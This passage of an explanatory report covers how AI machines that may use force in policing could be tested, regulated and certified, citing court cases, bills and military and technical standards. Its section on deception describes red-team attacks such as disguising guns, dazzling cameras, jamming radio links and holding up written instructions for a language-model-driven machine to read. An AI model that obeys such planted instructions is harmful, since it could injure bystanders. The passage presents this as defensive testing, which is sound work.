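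Silent operation, in which the machine makes decisions but doesn't act on them, works best for measuring false alarms. If the machine would have sprayed a man who turned out to be holding a phone, the mistake can be counted without hurting him. But officers don't find out what everyone was holding, and the cases they never resolve may be the hardest for the machine. Few people will have guns, so silent operation also provides little evidence about how often the machine would miss one.

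The number of useful encounters may be small too. The Dallas study described earlier had 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns and didn't shoot. If a machine made no errors in that many encounters, we could conclude only that its error rate was probably below about 1 in 570, even assuming that the encounters were independent and the people were all harmless.

Silent operation also can't show how people would respond to the machine. A drone's siren, for example, might make a frightened man reach for his phone. An officer may also end the encounter before the machine would have acted. Staged trials can supply some of the missing evidence. Actors move through a real school or street with phones, replica guns and other objects, while the machine, loaded with water instead of pepper gel, flies and gives spoken orders. An independent tester decides who carries what, and neither the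 operator nor the developer knows in advance.

A staged trial in a school should include fleeing students, a teacher who presses the panic button by mistake and a plain-clothes police officer with a gun, because a machine might wrongly pursue any of them. The virtual-reality study by McClurg and Wagner did not test this danger.

A cautious programme would start with recorded scenes, then move to silent operation and staged trials, and only then allow live use with light and voice. Each stage should have a pass mark set beforehand. Adding pepper gel would require its own trials and a stricter pass mark, even after success with light and voice.

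### Deception, incidents and updates

Some people will try to fool the machine. The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover them, because it assumes scenes are drawn at random and an attacker looks for the worst one. A machine could pass 30,000 ordinary trials and still miss a gun every time in one particular situation. Testers should pay a separate team to look for such failures. The team would disguise guns, make harmless people look armed, dazzle the cameras, send false alerts and jam the radio link. If the machine uses a language model, the team should also hold up written instructions for it to read. *Embodied AI* (2025) cites several studies of attacks on the models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements.

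The useful result is how much time, skill and money the team needed to make the machine fail. If two amateurs can do it in an afternoon, the machine isn't ready. Three months of unsuccessful attempts by specialists would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that an attack is impossible.

Even a thorough test will miss some faults, so operators should report incidents after the machine enters service. The reports should cover accidents, such as a 2018 case listed in *Embodied AI* in which a robot released bear spray and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. They should also cover near misses, as the rule on pointed guns does for police, and include the number of encounters in which nothing went wrong.

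Prompt reporting also matters. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute detected the problem in its cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026. It published the report a week later. A police department could report a mistaken use of force at least as quickly.

Incident counts can also show that a test underestimated a machine's error rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, four or more mistakes in the first 10,000 encounters would happen only about 2% of the time. A department could suspend the machine after that many minor errors, but it should do so immediately after even one mistaken use of serious force.

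After a software update, trials of the old version no longer put an upper limit on the machine's error rate. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes a framework for testing robots, reports that a newer model outscored an older one from the same company by 33 percentage points on physical tasks. An update might improve judgement by as much, or make it worse. Testers can run the old and new versions on identical scenes and examine every scene where their decisions differ, which takes far fewer trials than measuring each version separately. They also need scenes the developer has never seen, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

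Physical testing is quick for small sets of tasks. Once the equipment was in place, *Inspect Robots* could evaluate another model in 3 to 8 hours. If that covers the 80 trials in its main set of tasks, one robot would need 47 to 125 days of continuous work to run 30,000 trials. A department that received monthly updates could not finish testing one update on a single robot before the next arrived, so it would have to use more robots, rely more on simulation or accept fewer updates.

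## Laws and standards for machines that may use force

Courts, governments and armies already have rules about how sure a person must be before using force. None of these rules gives the required certainty as a number, but an engineer who sets a machine's decision threshold has to choose one.

### What American courts ask of an officer

In 1974 a Memphis police officer answering a report of a prowler shot a 15-year-old boy, Edward Garner, who was climbing a fence to get away. The officer was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. In the resulting case, *Tennessee v. Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that police may use deadly force on a fleeing suspect only when it is necessary, meaning that nothing less would stop the escape. The officer also needs probable cause to think there is a significant risk that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone. The Court added that officers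 should give a warning where feasible.

Probable cause requires more than a hunch, but in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) the US Supreme Court declined to express it as a percentage. Lawyers generally accept that a probability below 50% can be enough. In the threshold formula, a figure below 50% makes sense only if failing to stop an attacker is worse than harming a harmless person. The necessity requirement would restrain a machine more than probable cause would, because a drone that can follow a fleeing man rarely needs to shoot him to prevent his escape.

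*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers all force police use in a stop or arrest. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a convenience store, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was travelling in, and Graham ended up handcuffed with a broken foot. The Court decided that judges should assess whether force was reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, resisted or fled, and they should allow for split-second decisions. A reasonable mistake can therefore be lawful, and an officer who shot the man outside the shop might well win in court even if the object was a phone.

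In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that judges assessing an officer's use of force must consider everything relevant that the officer knew, since earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and fired two shots inside without being able to see in, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only the two seconds before the first shot and found that Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, an approach the Supreme Court rejected.

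For the officer outside the shop, this means the radio message counts, and so would a later call from the dispatcher withdrawing it. It is harder to say what a machine "knew". A drone might spray a student because it had not yet received a cancellation that was already on the school's server, much as the principal at Kenwood missed one on a phone. A sensible rule would treat the machine as having all the information in its owner's systems, because otherwise a department would benefit from a bad connection.

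The Court did not decide whether judges should count it against officers when they create the danger themselves, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The same question would arise if a drone flew within a metre of a frightened man and then treated his swing at it as an attack.

### International rules for police and soldiers

The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990, are stricter than American law but not binding. Officers should try non-violent means first and may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The principles don't specify how sure an officer must be that the threat is real, but they would almost never allow an expendable machine to kill when it is alone with a suspect.

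Some of the principles fit machines better because they apply to governments and commanders. Governments should evaluate new less-lethal weapons carefully to protect bystanders, and control how police use them. Senior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were using force unlawfully and did not do all they could to stop it. A police chief who keeps a drone flying after it has sprayed people by mistake several times would be in much the same position.

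Of these rules, only one, from the law of war, states a default for cases of doubt. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when they are unsure of the person's status. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost every attack, since some doubt nearly always remains. Britain declared that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after a proper assessment. The United States never ratified the protocol, but in 2023 it revised its military manual to require a similar presumption unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

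An engineer could easily build the presumption of civilian status into a machine by making "civilian" the default whenever the machine abstains, but this would be the wrong rule for a police machine. In war, soldiers may attack a sleeping enemy soldier because of who he is, whereas police may kill only because of what someone is about to do. Even if a police machine identified a man's gun with certainty, it would still have to determine whether he meant to use it.

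### Why a machine has no "reasonable officer"

The standard in *Graham v. Connor* makes allowances for human limits, because officers get frightened and have tenths of a second to interpret a movement. A machine may also respond in a fraction of a second, but someone chose its threshold and training images months earlier, with time to think, so that choice does not call for the same allowance.

Judges and jurors can also imagine being a police officer and hear other officers describe what they would have done, but they can do neither with a neural network. Comparing it with other networks would let the industry set its own standard, because if every detector on the market mistook phones for pistols, the mistake would look reasonable.

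Whether a careful police department would have used this machine, with this threshold, in this place is a better test than whether a reasonable officer who saw the same pictures would have fired. The officer test would excuse a machine for errors that come from human fear. The department test also suits the way software fails, because identical copies of a program may make the same mistake all over the country, while a court normally judges one officer's mistake in one encounter.

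American courts have some experience judging nonhuman detectors. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that if a genuine organisation has certified a drug-sniffing dog after controlled tests, judges can presume that the dog's alert gives police probable cause for a search. The defendant may still challenge the dog's reliability.

If courts treated gun detectors the same way, they could trust alerts that are almost always false. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, only about 1% of the detector's alerts were correct. In a certification test where half the scenes contained guns, 99.9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Judges would need the detector's record in places like the one where it raised the alert.

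### Who pays for a mistake

Americans usually sue over police violence under Section 1983, a federal law that applies to any "person" who violates someone's rights while using state authority. A machine isn't a person, so the victim would have to sue the operator or the city. An operator could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. There are so few cases about armed drones that this would often be a strong defence.

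A city can't claim this immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. This is hard to prove for an ordinary shooting. It might be easier for a machine, because a threshold that the department approved and loaded onto every drone looks very much like a policy. However, the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures covers only force that officials apply intentionally, so a city might argue that a drone that sprayed the wrong student had malfunctioned.

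The victim could also sue the manufacturer for negligence or a defective product, as the Kenwood students have done in part. Criminal law is harder to apply because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a machine lacks. *Warfare* (2026), a short overview of autonomous weapons, suggests that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon. It concedes that this may seem unfair if the weapon does something that person could not have predicted.

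### American proposals and their status

American lawmakers have mostly argued about whether police robots should carry weapons at all. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Lethal force by police robot | Less-lethal force by police robot | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | Banned | Allowed | City policy since the 2022 reversal |
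| California AB 2681 | Banned | Banned | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Banned | Banned | Passed the House; Senate put a similar ban in another bill |
| New York City Int. 871 (the Asimov Act) | Banned | Banned if injury is likely | In committee |
| De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act | Not included | Allowed in a federal pilot scheme | Introduced in both chambers of Congress |

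San Francisco's ban began as a temporary measure. Wessling reported in The Robot Report that the supervisors had sent the question back to a committee, which could bring it to another vote. In June 2026, EFF still described the ban as the city's policy.

Massachusetts has come closest to a statewide ban, and its bill has industry support. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mintz, reports that the House passed the bill 155–1 and that the robot maker Boston Dynamics testified for an earlier version. A company that sells robots to factories has good reason to fear that videos of armed robots will frighten its customers.

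In July, state senators added a similar ban to a large package on housing, research and business, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The House had already passed its own version, so Comerford, a state senator, expected a conference committee to negotiate the differences. By early December, there was no public sign that the ban had become law. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) was still reporting on bills that the two chambers had sent to such committees. Negotiators had dropped a similar ban from a 2024 package, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026).

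Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced New York City's police robot bill in April 2026, and the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026) lists it as being with the Committee on Public Safety. The headline of SamSearch's *New York City Council Advances Legislation to Ban Armed Police Robots*, which uses the name Asimov Act, overstates the bill's progress. The bill would cover any use of a police robot that is substantially likely to cause physical injury. A 2021 version covered uses likely to cause death or serious physical injury, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), which supported it. The new wording would do more to restrict an unarmed robot that rams people.

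Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* described bills in two other states, neither of which had passed at the time. The Montana bill would stop anyone, including police, from arming robots, and the Rhode Island bill would stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones.

A 2018 US federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it, and North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015. Neither law covers ground robots, and North Dakota's still lets police arm drones with less-lethal weapons. Guariglia (2026) warns in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF, that Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots, which is an overstatement for drones.

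### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban worry most about mission creep, in which police buy equipment for emergencies and end up using it routinely. EFF made this argument against San Francisco's plan in 2022, citing military Predator drones that had flown over protests. In 2026 EFF also urged cities and states not to buy armed drones or robots. Under a purchasing ban, a department would not have to explain during a crisis why it wasn't using an armed drone it already owned.

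A ban is also much easier to enforce than a limit on errors. An inspector can see whether a robot carries a weapon, but proving that it hardly ever attacks the wrong person could take tens of thousands of trials.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the best objection when he vetoed a ban with no exception for police. He wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force, or to protect officers. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that his argument repeated the police lobby's almost word for word. The bill's sponsor, Akilah Weber, felt "blindsided" by the late opposition and planned to try again, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024).

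Newsom's example matters because without the robot, police may send in officers with rifles. But the threat in such a case is unusually easy to identify. Police often know who has barricaded himself inside and that he is armed, and they usually have time to check. Lawmakers could write an exception for these cases without leaving a drone to identify what a stranger on a dark street is pulling out of a pocket.

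A ban also needs careful wording. Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* covers any device designed to threaten, incapacitate or injure someone, including chemical irritants, so the school drones with pepper gel would be illegal. Someone who knowingly operated one could go to prison for up to five years. Police could use armed robots only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, and for some testing and training. The property exception would not let police use a robot to blow up a suspect, as Dallas police did in 2016.

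The bill also makes it a crime for anyone, including police, to use any robot to "physically restrain" someone. That might cover a robot that blocks a corridor to slow down a school shooter, which is among the least harmful things a machine can do in an attack. The bill's exception for training seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to itself and to destroying property, but not to dealing with explosives, so bomb squads might not be allowed to practise.

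The measures in the table cover robots and drones, not fixed cameras that summon armed officers, so none of them would have helped the students at Kenwood.

### Less-lethal or remotely controlled machines

A second group would let police use machines that carry less-lethal weapons or that a person controls. A less-lethal weapon reduces the harm from a mistake, while remote control gives a person a chance to prevent one. The robot Dallas police used had a human operator but carried explosives, whereas a drone that chose its own targets for pepper gel would be less-lethal but have no operator.

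The Office of Senator Jim Justice describes the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act as a way to protect officers, hostages, bystanders and suspects. The bill would have the FAA run a pilot scheme for police drones with "non-lethal" weapons, like Tasers, and create a quick approval process for tactical teams facing events such as mass shootings. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027.

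Tasers have killed people, so "non-lethal" is a poor name, but the bill's basic argument is sound. A suspect is much more likely to survive a shock than a bullet. If the drone replaces an armed officer, everyone may be safer.

However, police might also use the drone where they would otherwise have waited or talked. The earlier table of invented losses assigned a loss of 100 to killing a harmless person and 10 to spraying one with pepper gel. On those figures, replacing one mistaken killing with a mistaken spraying would reduce the loss by 90, and nine extra mistaken sprayings would cancel that benefit. A useful pilot scheme would therefore record what officers would probably have done without the drone.

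The FAA also seems an odd choice to judge the results, since it knows a lot about whether a drone might fall on someone but has no particular expertise in whether an operator can tell a phone from a gun.

### Permission under certification

Under a third approach, police could use an armed machine once an independent body had confirmed that it met fixed error limits. None of the measures in the table works this way. The best argument for it is that a ban excludes machines with low error rates along with those with high ones, and would still do so if machines became much better than officers at recognising weapons. Certification would also give manufacturers a reason to compete on restraint.

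Nobody currently has the evidence to issue such a certificate. The tests would be expensive, and each software update would require more. Customers and courts might also treat the certificate as proof that a machine was right in a particular case, as the drug-dog ruling suggests. A manufacturer might use it as a defence against a victim's lawsuit.

For now, a ban on armed police machines, with a narrow exception for barricaded suspects, is the most defensible of the three. The ban can be lifted if good evidence appears, whereas a department that has spent millions on armed drones will be reluctant to give them up. But certification of gun-detecting cameras is worth starting immediately, since schools already use them and the ban wouldn't cover them.

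### Military rules

The main American military rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

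Two of the directive's requirements would be useful for police machines. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. And if a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. That is a form of abstention, though uncertainty about the target doesn't in itself trigger it.

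International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Any agreement would mainly govern armed conflict, so countries would still need their own rules for the police.

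Public opinion seems to favour strict limits on fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People were more willing to accept AI that advised a human or did nothing lethal, so the results don't suggest a general rejection of military AI. The survey did not cover police use.

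### Technical standards

Most safety standards for robots don't cover the deliberate use of force. ISO 13482, the 2014 international standard for personal care robots, excludes military and "public force" robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, also excludes law enforcement and military uses. Engineers have limits on how hard a robot arm may press against a worker, but these are meant to prevent injury, and a machine designed to ram an attacker at 60 miles an hour would exceed them in normal operation.

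Standards for self-driving vehicles are a more useful model. UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a car's camera system misidentifies an object. Mistaking a phone for a gun is the same kind of failure. But neither standard specifies how sure a machine should be before it hurts someone on purpose.

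The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers weapons and calls for more thorough checks on software that controls dangerous equipment without human intervention. It mainly addresses accidents, such as a missile that launches by itself. A machine that works as designed but fires at a person it has misidentified doesn't fit easily into that category. The test methods that American bomb squads use for their robots measure skills such as climbing stairs and handling objects. No published standard appears to set limits on both false alarms and misses for a machine that uses force against people.

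### What a restraint standard would specify

A standard of calibrated restraint would have to fill that gap. The table lists what the standard would need and what existing work it could build on.

| Part | What it would specify | Closest existing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | Which actions the machine may take, where, and at what probability of a threat | The police exceptions in the Massachusetts bill |
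| Error limits | Maximum rates of false alarms and misses, and a yearly limit on people harmed | None |
| Evidence | Independent tests under realistic conditions | Directive 3000.09 |
| Logs | What the machine detected, received and did, including when it held back | Quarterly police reports in the Massachusetts bill |
| Responsible person | Who approves the settings and who approves each harmful use | The UN principles on senior officers |
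| Suspension | Which errors stop its use, and who may allow it again | None |

The permitted uses should form a closed list, so that anything not on it is forbidden. Each use should be specific enough for a tester to check, such as "sounding a siren inside a school after two people have confirmed a gun." "Protecting students" would be too vague.

The two error limits are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a standard allowed a machine to mistake 1 harmless person in 10,000 for an attacker. With the bell-shaped curves used earlier, a fairly good sensor with a *d′* of 3 could meet that limit only by missing 76% of real attackers. To miss no more than 10%, it would need a *d′* of about 5. A machine might reach that level with more cameras or a second look. If it can't, the right response is to restrict it to milder actions, for which a looser limit on false alarms is acceptable.

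A standard needs a yearly limit on mistakes as well as a maximum error rate, because a machine that is used often can meet the rate and still harm many people. A city whose drones approached 200 harmless people a day would be allowed about seven mistakes a year at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A lower yearly limit would force the city to improve the drones or use them less. For fixed cameras, the standard would have to count alerts per camera instead of encounters. Even one false alert per camera per year would mean about 19 a day across the 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County.

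The evidence for approval should come from a tester whom the manufacturer neither chooses nor pays directly. Approval should cover only the software version that the tester examined and the setting where the tests took place. A detector that passed in a bright school corridor would need new tests before anyone used it in a car park at night.

Logs should show the images, the estimated probability, the threshold, the software version and every message the machine received, with times. They should also record what the operator saw and approved. The Massachusetts bill would make police publish the date, target and reason for each use of an armed robot, but it wouldn't require them to report whether the target was harmless or when the robot withheld force. Anyone the machine harms should be able to get the full record. Because most of the footage would show people who had done nothing wrong,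 the police department should delete it after a few weeks unless someone has complained or the machine has used force.

The standard should name one official who approves the threshold and has the power to switch the machine off. The operator should answer for each decision to approve harmful force. But if an operator with two seconds to decide accepts a misleading score, it would be unfair to blame the operator alone, because the official would have had months to notice that the scores were misleading.

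After one mistaken use of serious force, every machine running the same software should stop using force, including those in other cities, because they may all share the fault. The department that made the mistake shouldn't lift the suspension itself. It should have a plan for working without the machine, or it will be under pressure to turn it back on before anyone knows what went wrong.
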